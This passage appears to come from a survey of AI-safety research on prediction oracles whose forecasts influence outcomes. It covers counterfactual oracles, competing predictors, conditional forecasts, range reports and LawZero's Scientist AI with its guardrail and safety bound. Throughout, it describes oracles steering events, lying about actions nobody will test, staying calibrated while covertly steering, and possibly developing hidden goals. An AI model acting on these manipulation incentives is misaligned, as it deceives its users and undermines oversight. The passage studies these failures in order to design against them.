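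After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle could foresee this and would forecast a week in which the town hears the second oracle's answer. Two firms could make this mistake if each runs its own counterfactual oracle and makes its own draw. When one firm erases its report, drivers still hear the other's, so the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the other firm's report. If the two oracles are alike, both will end up reporting about 60%. To avoid this, the firms would need to share one draw.

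Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of harmless answers. This limits what a clever oracle could hide in its answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer. If the town's oracle could answer only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, then answering 100% would still earn the best score. Such an oracle suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

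### Predicting the next observation as if the prediction were erased

The same idea works without a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an oracle that predicts the next item in a record. The record contains past observations, the oracle's past predictions, and a mark wherever someone erased a prediction. To ask about the coming week, engineers add the mark to the end of the record. The oracle then predicts what usually follows an erasure, which for the town is a 30% chance of a shortage.

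This requires that nothing leaks. If *h* is the record so far, *e* the erasure mark and *o* the next observation, then

P(*o* | *h*, *e*, *p*) = P(*o* | *h*, *e*, *p*′)

for any two predictions *p* and *p*′. In other words, once a prediction is erased, its content makes no difference to what happens next. A clerk who saw the erased forecasts and warned a few friends to fill up would break this condition.

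Armstrong suggests asking the same oracle for its prediction with and without the mark, and using the gap as a measure of influence. For the town the two answers are 30% and 60%, so the gap is 30 points. The comparison is easy to make, but it is only as accurate as the oracle's model of how people react. The gap can also be zero when a very different announcement would have come true as well. Suppose the risk of a run on the bank is 20% if nobody announces anything, and announcing either 20% or 95% would come true. An oracle that would announce 20% has a gap of zero, even though it could have announced 95% and been just as accurate.

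Random erasure determines which towns hear a forecast, so engineers can also check the effect of publishing without relying on the oracle's model. They can compare how often towns run dry after erased reports and after published ones. If the rates are 30% and 45%, an average result would reach significance with about 80 towns in each group, according to Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula.

A more selective version ignores only some of the ways a prediction can affect the outcome. The town might want a forecast that accounts for the extra tanker the council will send after reading it, but not for panic among drivers. The oracle would then calculate with panic held at the level it would have reached without the forecast, and let everything else respond normally. This requires a good causal model of the town, which is much more than the oracle needs to predict what follows an erasure.

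### Treating people's reaction as given

People who want to know what will happen after the announcement need the 60% report instead. As before, repeated retraining moves the report from 30% to 45%, then to 52.5%, and on towards 60%. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Retraining doesn't reward steering because each round treats the latest shortage rate as fixed. Suppose the oracle reports *r* and shortages then occur at a rate *q*. Under the Brier penalty, training pushes the report up or down in proportion to 2(*q* − *r*), which is zero only when the report is accurate. If training also counted the report's effect on drivers, there would be a second push. At 60%, the first push is zero but the second is still upwards, which is why the best-scoring report is 100%. Programmers block the second push with a stop-gradient,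 which makes the software use the value of *q* but ignore its dependence on *r*.

This also explains why retraining doesn't favour whichever of the bank's two honest reports scores better. The push is zero at both, and no training step compares their penalties.

The starting point determines which honest report retraining reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank where the honest reports of the chance of a run are 10%, 60% and 90%. With their formula, retraining that starts at 55% ends at 10%, and retraining that starts at 65% ends at 90%. It moves away from 60% because a small error there grows by about a fifth each round. So although the training doesn't favor a bank run, whoever supplies the first batch of data may still determine whether one happens.

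The oracle's reports can also fail to settle under repeated retraining. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the oracle reports 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% of them die, so the retrained oracle reports 20%. The hospital then withholds the extra care, and the death rate returns to 90%. The reports keep alternating, and each is wrong by 70 points. An oracle that chose its report to get the best score would be worse for patients, because it would always report exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care.

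Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by mixing models at random. They consider no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Suppose such an algorithm produces *T* models in turn, and the builders pick one at random for each forecast. The mixture is then stable to within Regret(*T*)/*T*, meaning that no single model would have done better by more than this bound on the data the mixture produces. Under the Brier or logarithmic score, this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*.

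The result is impressive because it assumes nothing about how people react. Finding one stable model can be impossible, as in the hospital, and where reactions are strong it can be PPAD-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method. But stability is a weaker property for a mixture of models. In the hospital, gradient descent would produce reports hovering around 70%. About two in seven patients would get a report slightly over 70%, and 20% of them would die. The rest would get one slightly under 70%, and 90% of them would die. The reports would look calibrated because the average death rate is 70%, but each would be wrong by about 20 or 50 points.

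Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is easier to certify than the best score and needs little beyond retraining. But it doesn't guarantee a good result, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest loss. An oracle's users could accept a high loss, since an honest forecast may well concern something hard to predict. The more practical problem for the town is that announcing 60% doubles the risk it would have faced with no announcement.

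Selection can still bring the incentive back, for example if engineers tune the training settings by comparing scores on live forecasts.

### Forecasting each action, with two predictors in competition

A hospital that uses the oracle to make a decision can do better by asking for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it, and then choosing. The honest answers are 20% and 90%, and they stay correct whatever the oracle reports.

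But a single oracle has a reason to lie about one of these forecasts. Its expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and only 0.09 if not, because a death rate of 90% is more predictable than one of 20%. If it reports that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care, so nobody tests the false forecast and the oracle gets the smaller penalty. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule can prevent this for a single predictor if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

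To remove this incentive, Hudson uses two predictors and scores each by how much it beats the other. For each action, the hospital uses the more favorable of the two forecasts. The table shows the results for predictor A, whose score is B's penalty minus its own.

| Reports | Hospital's choice | A's penalty | B's penalty | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim 95% with care, 90% without | No extra care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
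| A is honest, B claims 95% with care | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.72 | +0.56 |
| Both are honest | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| B is honest, A claims 5% without care | No extra care | 0.81 | 0.09 | −0.72 |

If both predictors give the same dishonest prediction, either can improve its score by switching to an honest one, and neither can gain by switching away once both are honest. Making the outcome more predictable lowers both predictors' penalties by the same amount, so the effect cancels out of the score.

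Hudson proves this for any number of actions and outcomes and for two or more predictors. When no predictor can improve its score by changing its own report, the decision-maker takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the true probabilities, and every forecast for that action is honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result. Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so builders would have to add them deliberately.

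In the fuel shortage example, suppose the council can either say nothing or tell everyone to fill up. The two predictors privately report risks of 30% and 80%, and the council says nothing. The method gives the council a forecast for each choice without requiring the council to put a value on every possible outcome.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes, because the predictor is not penalized for slightly wrong predictions about them. A decision-maker can fix this by sometimes choosing at random, and with two predictors it can choose randomly only among actions it would be willing to take. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues required some chance of taking every action, including terrible ones. Always choosing an action on which the predictors disagree would also work in theory, but then the slightest random error would determine the choice.

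Actions also need fairly detailed descriptions. In Hudson's example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast can still affect what they order there. A detailed list of actions can be very long, but the diner can repeatedly divide it in half and ask about each half, so 1,024 actions take about ten comparisons.

Hudson also added competition to the toy experiment in which small networks forecasting eight actions had learned to manipulate a simulated decision-maker. In one version, a network competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, two slightly different forecasts competed, both produced by randomly switching off parts of one network. Both kinds of network became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving for longer than they had with the manipulative networks.

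Hudson then tried to remove manipulation from networks that had already learned it. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, which makes sense because the two training signals are nearly the same. The slightly different forecasts worked faster and removed more of the manipulation. Hudson suspects that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster has an incentive to get its action chosen. The results are encouraging, but the world in the experiment was itself a small random network and contained nothing resembling a driver or a doctor.

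The theorem assumes that the predictors have the same information. Suppose B knows nothing and always reports 50%. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so A's score is 0.25 minus its own penalty, and A again gains from a predictable outcome. If the hospital averages the two forecasts, which Hudson's theory allows with two predictors, A can report 95% with care and 90% without. The averages are then 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds care, and A scores 0.16 instead of the 0.09 it would get by reporting honestly.

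Two copies of one model have the same information, but each must treat the other's report as fixed. If a copy expects the other to give the same report it does, even a false one, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports and has no incentive to be honest. Hudson leaves the case of predictors with different information as an open problem.

### Conditioning on whatever carries the influence

A forecast can also be conditioned on things other than actions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider any variable through which a report might affect the outcome. In the town, this could be whether there is a rush on the pumps. Suppose an announcement of *p* sets off a rush with probability *p*, and the risk of a shortage is 30% without a rush and 80% with one. The overall risk is 0.3(1 − *p*)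 + 0.8*p*, which is the same 0.3 + 0.5*p* as before, so it still depends on the announcement. But the conditional forecast "30% without a rush, 80% with one" is correct whatever anyone announces.

Making forecasts conditional on how people respond can allow honest answers to questions that otherwise have none. In one of Boeken and colleagues' examples, a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, but it is correct to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it.

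The report must affect the outcome only through the conditioning variable. If the announcement also prompts the refinery to send another tanker, conditioning on "rush or no rush" is not enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that builders who know only which variables affect which cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists unless this condition holds, though they admit that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

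A proper score doesn't always reward a correct forecast. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. An oracle can falsely forecast a terrible jam on Route A so that everyone takes Route B. Its forecast for Route B is accurate, and it is never penalised for the lie about Route A.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't, in general, remove the incentive to steer the outcome. They consider people who respond to an honest forecast by choosing a situation that is hard to predict, and to one particular, slightly wrong forecast by choosing one that is easy to predict. The oracle gains more from the easier situation than it loses by being slightly wrong. The builders can't rule this case out because they don't know how people will respond, and a score that rewards honesty in every other case will fail in this one. The oracle may then lie even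 about the situation that occurs, where its builders can check the forecast.

They propose two solutions. In the first, the decision-maker rewards the oracle mainly for good results and adds a small bonus for accuracy. In the hospital example, the oracle might get 1 point if the patient survives and up to half a point for an accurate forecast. An honest forecast leads to extra care and earns an average of 0.8 for survival and 0.42 for accuracy, a total of 1.22. Lying about extra care earns an average of 0.1 for survival and 0.46 for accuracy, a total of 0.56. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected results between any two actions, so the designer needs to know roughly how large that difference is.

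This solution gives up much of what an oracle's builders wanted, because they have to write down how good each outcome is and reward the system for what happens in the world. A capable system might then look for other ways to get the same reward. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or ability to report them.

The other way out is to subtract the part of the penalty that comes from unpredictability. Engineers can't do this from a single outcome, but they can estimate it if several similar towns hear the same report. If *n* towns hear a report *r* and a fraction *x* of them run dry, the penalty is

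(*x* − *r*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in *x*, so on average the penalty equals the squared gap between the report and the true probability that results from it. For the town, the average penalty is 0 for a report of 60% and 0.04 for a report of 100%. The ordinary Brier penalty favors the 100% report, with an average of 0.20 compared with 0.24 for the 60% report.

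This method works with only two towns, though a larger group makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't require a variable that carries all the influence, as long as an honest answer exists. But the outcomes must be independent, so it would fail if one refinery strike hit every town at once, and it can't help with a single national election. It also doesn't solve the bank's problem, where reports of 20% and 95% both have an average penalty of zero. The score gives the oracle no reason to choose one over the other, so its choice could depend on some other preference.

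### Reporting a range that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig's proposal starts from this last problem. People consult an oracle because they want to act on its answer, so Heitzig accepts that answers influence what happens and tries to remove the oracle's choice between them. The oracle reports a set of numbers instead of a single number, and a fixed rule determines which set.

Write C for the reported set and *f*(C) for the chance of a shortage after the town hears it. If the oracle announces nothing, C is empty and the chance is 30%. A reader may take only part of C seriously, for example its upper end, so Heitzig requires that

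C = { *f*(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including the empty part }.

The oracle reports a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set people act on, the resulting probability is in the set, and every probability in the set could arise this way. Several sets may meet both conditions. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one.

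The smallest set can be awkward. For the town, it contains 30%, 45%, 52.5% and so on, as well as 60%, and possibly other numbers that depend on how drivers react to hearing several at once. Heitzig therefore suggests allowing only unbroken ranges. Under certain conditions, the answer then runs from the probability without an announcement to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there. For the town, this range is 30% to 60%.

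The town meets some of these conditions but may not meet all of them. The chance of a shortage must rise smoothly with the number announced, or at least never fall, and 0.3 + 0.5*p* does that. The effect of hearing a range must also fall within the range of effects of hearing the individual numbers in it. Announcing 30% leads to a 45% chance of a shortage and announcing 60% leads to a 60% chance, so announcing "30% to 60%" must lead to a chance between 45% and 60%. If drivers reacted to the middle of the range, the chance would be 52.5%, which meets this condition. If the vagueness alarmed them and pushed the chance to 70%, the oracle would have to report a wider range.

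A smallest set exists even without these conditions. In the earlier flood example, engineers open the sluices whenever the forecast is 30% or more. No single number is honest there, but the range from 5% to 60% is honest because the true chance is always either 5% or 60%. In the bank example, if the risk is 20% with no announcement, the oracle reports only 20% and leaves out 95%, which would also have come true if reported.

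Heitzig defends leaving out such answers because a person who starts without a forecast and asks repeatedly would never reach them. But leaving them out may hide something people would want to know. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about a startup whose chance of success could be 10%, 80% or 90%, depending on which the oracle announces. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%, and the basic rule leads to a set that includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. A variant of the rule includes every honest single number and gives 10% to 90%. Builders have to choose between the two rules in advance, so they keep some discretion, though the oracle does not.

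The obvious drawback of reporting a range is vagueness. A council that would order an extra tanker if the probability reached 50% learns little from "30% to 60%". A guardrail could still use the range by blocking any plan whose upper risk estimate is too high.

Training is harder. Heitzig would have a network predict how people would react to each possible report, and a separate program search for the smallest set. But the town hears only one report, so there are no outcomes to train the network on for the others. Heitzig lists this as an open question. The paper includes a worked example but no experiment with a trained oracle. Heitzig also suggests using the rule to break ties between fixed points in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI.

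### Which remedy suits which question

The choice depends mainly on what people want to know and how many comparable cases they have. Where it makes sense, the last column gives the resulting answer for the town.

| Type of question | Suitable remedy | Answer for the town |
|---|---|---|
| The report can't affect the outcome, as with rain | An ordinary proper score | Not applicable |
| What would happen if nobody heard the forecast, including for a single event | A counterfactual oracle, with an outcome that a program can check | 30% |
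| What will happen after publication, if people react smoothly and only one answer is honest | Repeated retraining with the outcome treated as given | 60%, after several rounds |
| The same, with many independent cases that hear the same report | A score that subtracts unpredictability | 60% |
| Which of several actions to take | Competing predictors with the same information | 30% if the council says nothing, 80% if it tells drivers to fill up |
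| What will happen in each situation that the report might bring about | A forecast for each situation, with a score that doesn't reward steering between them | 30% without a rush, 80% with one |
| What will happen after publication, if several answers might be honest | A range chosen by a fixed rule, once someone has solved the training problem | 30% to 60%, if drivers don't overreact to a range |

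## Training a predictor on fixed data with no reward for consequences

The remedies so far adjust the reward so that an oracle gains nothing by steering events. Bengio and colleagues at LawZero want to go further and remove every training signal that depends on what happens after the oracle answers. Their reason, given in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, is that developers train today's assistants to please people, which amounts to training them to care about the consequences of their outputs.

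The proposed system has three parts. The Predictor gives probabilities, the Explainer suggests statements that might help explain the evidence, and ordinary software called the scaffold decides which answers to release.

### One news sentence, step by step

Suppose the *Valley Courier*, an invented newspaper, printed this sentence on 3 March 2026: "The Alder Lake dam has passed its safety inspection." The Scientist AI would learn from it like this:

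1. A program rewrites the sentence as a statement about who said what: "The *Valley Courier* reported on 3 March 2026 that the Alder Lake dam had passed its safety inspection." This is true even if the dam failed.
2. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs keep a plain factual form, such as "The seepage meter at Alder Lake read 40 litres a minute at 06:00 on 4 March 2026."
3. The Explainer adds the claim itself, "The Alder Lake dam passed its safety inspection", as a hidden variable that is either true or false. It must do this for every reported claim. It can also add other possible explanations, such as "The *Courier* copied the owner's press release."
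4. The Predictor gives each hidden statement a probability, and training moves these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what the evidence supports given some starting assumptions.
5. People ask their questions in the plain factual form.

Bengio and colleagues call the rewriting "contextualization". It also works on sentences that are neither true nor false. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello.

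To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of dams like this one pass their inspections, and the *Courier* would print its sentence with probability 60% if the dam had passed and 10% if it hadn't. The report then multiplies the odds of a pass by six, from 4:1 to 24:1, which is a posterior probability of 96%. If the seepage reading is ten times as likely at a dam that failed its inspection as at one that passed, it lowers the odds to 2.4:1, or about 71%.

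If a hundred websites copied the *Courier*'s story, an ordinary language model trained on those pages would become more likely to write that the dam had passed. But the posterior would stay at 71%, because the copies add no evidence about the dam. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, make the same point about an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. Once a program has attributed each claim to its source, the model learns mostly about the people who make such claims.

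In symbols, the target for a question *y* in a context *x* is

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the fixed set of *n* records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any evidence. The prior favours causal models of the world that have short descriptions. The training loss must be zero when all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior, and positive otherwise.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, because there are far too many hidden statements. Training can still penalise probabilities that don't fit together. In the example, 80%, 60% and 10% imply a 50% chance that the *Courier* would print the sentence (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). If a network gave those three figures but put that chance at 90%, its probabilities would be inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the loss but don't specify its exact formula.

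The finished Predictor can answer directly or average over hidden statements that the Explainer proposes. Asked whether the river gauge below the dam will rise above the flood mark this month, it might estimate 1% if the dam passed and 9% if it failed. If the dam has a 71% chance of passing, the average is about 3%. People can also read the statements behind that figure.

The network starts with random weights. Starting from a pretrained language model would take much less compute, but such a model has already learned to imitate people who have goals.

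### What training may not use

The ban on feedback covers the loss, the rule for updating the weights, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences have happened, are predicted, or are just what the designers would like.

| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
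| Rewarding a forecast because it came true after drivers read it | No |
| Keeping whichever version scored better on published forecasts | No |
| Rewarding answers because they should prevent shortages | No |
| Keeping whichever version fits the fixed records better | Yes |
| Training the Predictor to estimate what would happen if it announced 60% | Yes |
| Adding this month's shortages to the records for a later training run | Yes |
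| Having the scaffold withhold an answer that would probably cause harm | Yes |

So the ban applies to well-meant preferences too. Fornasiere and colleagues, for example, count a classifier trained with double weight on one of its classes as having a preference. If engineers doubled the weight on floods in the logarithmic score, an oracle whose honest estimate of the risk was 30% would get its best expected score by reporting about 46%. Many engineers would call that caution, but under this design caution belongs in the scaffold, where people can see it and change it.

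Training on old news, as Turtel and colleagues did, is compatible with the ban, but updating a system's weights every evening on the results of its own live forecasts would break it. The builders can still keep the Predictor up to date by adding outcomes to the training data for a later run, as long as they don't choose its successor by comparing track records on published forecasts.

The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats an announcement as an outside action and estimates the outcome for each number *q* the scaffold might announce. For the fuel shortage, a good Predictor would estimate 0.3 + 0.5*q*. The scaffold then looks for a fixed point, where the estimate equals *q*, and finds 60%. Most of these announcements never happen, so there are few records of what would follow them, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately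 is an open problem.

When there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, the honest forecasts were 20% and 95%, so a rule that prefers the lower predicted risk of harm would select 20%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least certain forecast. That would also select 20%, which is closer to an even chance. But if the honest forecasts were 5% and 60%, the first rule would select 5% and the second 60%, so somebody has to decide which rule to use. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold announces roughly the number with the smallest gap. In the flood example that is 30%, which is still 25 points too high.

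### A stricter version of the ban

Some bias towards one outcome might remain even without explicit rewards for consequences. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a symmetry condition, which requires training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of future outcomes that the prior does not distinguish.

In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line. It steps right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in this range is a fixed point: announcing it makes it correct. A Predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. It would steer the marker there while remaining perfectly calibrated, so no method of scoring its forecasts would reveal the steering.

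A Predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't pull the marker towards +5 from both sides. It must announce exactly 50% at position 0, and if it announces 70% at −3, it must announce 30% at +3. It could still pull the marker towards 0, because that behaviour is symmetrical. The result also depends on a prior that treats the mirrored announcements as equally likely.

Real events rarely have such a neat mirror image. Bengio and colleagues admit that the condition is strong and hard to test from outside, and they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the ban on explicit signals.

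### The safety argument and its bound

During training, a network passes through many imperfect versions before it gets close to the posterior, and the safety argument is about the chance that one of these versions is dangerous.

The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The scaffold includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the risk of that event. The guardrail measures this increase in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the event. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

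The designers also limit how much the system as a whole may raise the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed this limit. The argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor has four premises.

**Serious harm takes many coordinated errors.** The Predictor would have to understate the risk on many questions, and keep its answers consistent with each other, to help a harmful plan. The argument doesn't cover a disaster that one ordinary mistake could cause.

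**Dangerous Predictors are rare among equally accurate ones.** Randomly initialised networks can be sorted into narrow bands by their loss. The networks in a band are about equally far from the posterior, but they err in different places, and few make exactly the errors that a harmful plan requires. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training.

C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training could increase that fraction only by accident.

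**The posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail.** Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish this. If 200 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.02, and the effects added up, a 1% risk would become 36%. If the posterior were dangerous, Predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be near 1.

The theorem is then short:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

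Suppose training ends in a low-loss band 90% of the time and in a higher-loss band 10% of the time. Suppose also that before training, 1 in a billion networks in the low band and 2 in a billion in the high band are dangerous. If training multiplies these fractions by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.9 × 1 in a million plus 0.1 × 2 in a million, or 1.1 in a million. The theorem applies the high band's fraction to both bands, so its bound is 2 in a million.

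The bound is only as good as the two numbers that go into it, as these invented cases show.

| R_shell | C_bad | Bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1, so no protection |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many networks and looking for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. This search could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous networks, but it could not establish that claim.

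### How small are the two numbers likely to be?

Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

The paper states that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is a poor guess here, because a network that takes gentle wording as a sign of safety could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If one network in 1,000 had it, R_shell would be around 1 in 1,000 or higher. The paper's appendix allows for something like this, noting that the rarity could disappear if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss.

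C_bad matters even more. Bengio's conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* illustrates rarity with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But engineers train networks that play Go extremely well, so training can find something that rare when the training signal favours it. The Predictor's safety therefore depends on whether training on honest prediction ever favours harm by accident.

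That seems less likely than under a reward for results in the world, which is an advantage of the design, but the comparison doesn't tell us how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues propose a useful test of whether features that affect training, such as gradient size, also predict which networks behave dangerously among those with similar losses. A strong link would mean that C_bad could be large.

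A weaker result holds without the premise about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it ends up safe if the posterior is safe. This doesn't guarantee the safety of a network that stops short of the posterior, as every real network will.

### Objections and replies

*A network might develop goals that nobody rewarded.* To predict people well, it needs some model of how they plan, and training might lead it to use that model to pursue its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal is dangerous only if it produces coordinated errors, which are rare and penalised by the loss. For this reason, they require training to include questions about harm. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out, though the scaffold may include past exchanges in a question. The main weakness in their argument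 is that a few critical errors may add very little to the total loss.

*The network might represent facts that its statements leave out.* For example, its internal calculations might track a crack in the dam that none of its statements mentions. This is the diamond-in-the-vault problem, and the impossibility theorems on latent facts apply to non-agentic predictors too. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. The Explainer must express its reasons as statements, and the Predictor assigns each statement a probability, so a reason that doesn't support the conclusion increases the loss.

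In the talk, Bengio argues that a partial solution would be good enough for a guardrail. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor might still answer "unknown" to questions it could answer, but its confident answers would be reliable. The guardrail could treat "unknown" as unsafe. Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio would ask whether the probability of harm lies in a given range, such as 90% to 95%. The data and the prior determine the answer, even if it is very hard to compute. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and a guardrail that often got "unknown" would block a lot of harmless plans.

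*The factual form might not keep its meaning.* Most of the records will be reports of what people said, so a hidden variable labelled "the dam is safe" could come to mean "the owner would call the dam safe", which may predict newspaper articles better than the dam's real condition does. The reply is that the real condition also explains meter readings, repairs and later accidents, so one variable with the intended meaning gives a shorter explanation of all the evidence. This is plausible where there are many measurements, but less convincing for somebody's intentions, which nobody measures.

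Bengio and colleagues call this an assumption to test. Testers could paraphrase or translate a question and check that the factual answer stays the same. They could also check that factual answers differ from answers about what people would say. Bengio conceded in the talk that he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning. The worry is plausible, because in tests by Canavan and colleagues, methods meant to find factual accuracy often picked up political leaning instead.

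*The posterior might be wrong.* If the records contain nothing about a new chemical's toxicity, the posterior may put the risk at 1% when it is really 30%, and the guardrail would then let the plan through. The Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, which defines danger using the same posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit and say their argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. An honest posterior should at least reflect uncertainty about an unfamiliar chemical, which is a reason to make the guardrail cautious.

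*Nobody has supplied the program that rewrites the sources.* The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm. The proposed safeguard is to attribute a statement to its source unless it is clearly a measurement, a computation or a proof, since little is lost by attributing a doubtful one. The line between factual and attributed statements is still unclear. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of the factual form, though it elsewhere treats scientific theories as things people have said. If a rain gauge is blocked, "The gauge read zero" can safely be recorded as fact, but "No rain fell" cannot. At the scale of the internet, another AI would probably have to make these choices, and any consistent bias in them would become part of the evidence.

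### Does good thinking require goals?

An older objection applies to any oracle. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan what to learn, condense what it observes, choose among a huge number of possible answers, and perhaps improve its own code. Very few arrangements of a computer's memory would do all this well, so something must push strongly towards those few. He concluded that building an oracle would be about as hard as the rest of the safety problem, not that it would be impossible.

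LawZero addresses this by separating the parts that search from the part that judges. The Explainer can search for ideas, and the scaffold can look things up or run calculations, but the Predictor only assigns probabilities to what they produce. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but trustworthy checker can use advice from a powerful prover without trusting it. They allow the generator, their name for the part that proposes ideas, to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally.

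The Predictor also doesn't need to plan what to learn. If two theories fit all the records equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. People can run that experiment if they want to know which theory is right.

This is a good answer to the claim that the part giving the probabilities must have goals of its own, but it doesn't remove the strong optimization that worried Yudkowsky. Some of that optimization comes from the training algorithm, which has a fixed target, and some from the Explainer's search for useful statements. The comparison with proofs is also imperfect, because a proof checker is exact, while the Predictor is a neural network that a clever argument might fool. Bengio said in the talk that agents working under such a guardrail would need a design that stopped them from exploiting its weaknesses.

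### Criticism and progress by late 2026

Outside critics have questioned both the idea and the timing. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agentic one, and that the training method falls short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. That objection applies less to the 2026 design, which trains the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

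Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the method would be so solid in practice. They also fear it will arrive too late, because the leading models are improving fast and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while training a Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio said a convincing demonstration would take more computing power and a lot of engineering over the next year or two.

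Neither of LawZero's 2026 papers reports an experiment, and the July paper leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

A cheaper experiment would train a pretrained language model further on contextualised records. Bengio and colleagues say this could give evidence that their approach makes a model safer and its reasoning more accurate. But the safety bound would be much harder to apply, because R_shell would then be the fraction of dangerous networks among those that already imitate people, and there is less reason to expect that fraction to be tiny.

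### Choosing the conditions for a pretrained model

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using the pretrained language model itself as the predictor. They compare the process that collects its training text to a camera pointed at the world. The prompt represents words the camera has already recorded, and the model predicts what the camera will record next.

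To forecast the river this way, engineers could write the heading of a gauge log for 14 March 2027, add the readings up to that morning, and look at the probability the model gives each possible next number. Like LawZero's plan, pretraining uses fixed text and no feedback from deployment. The main difference is that Hubinger and colleagues ask only what the camera would record, which avoids having to extract the model's knowledge of hidden facts. For harder problems, they would have the model predict what human experts would write.

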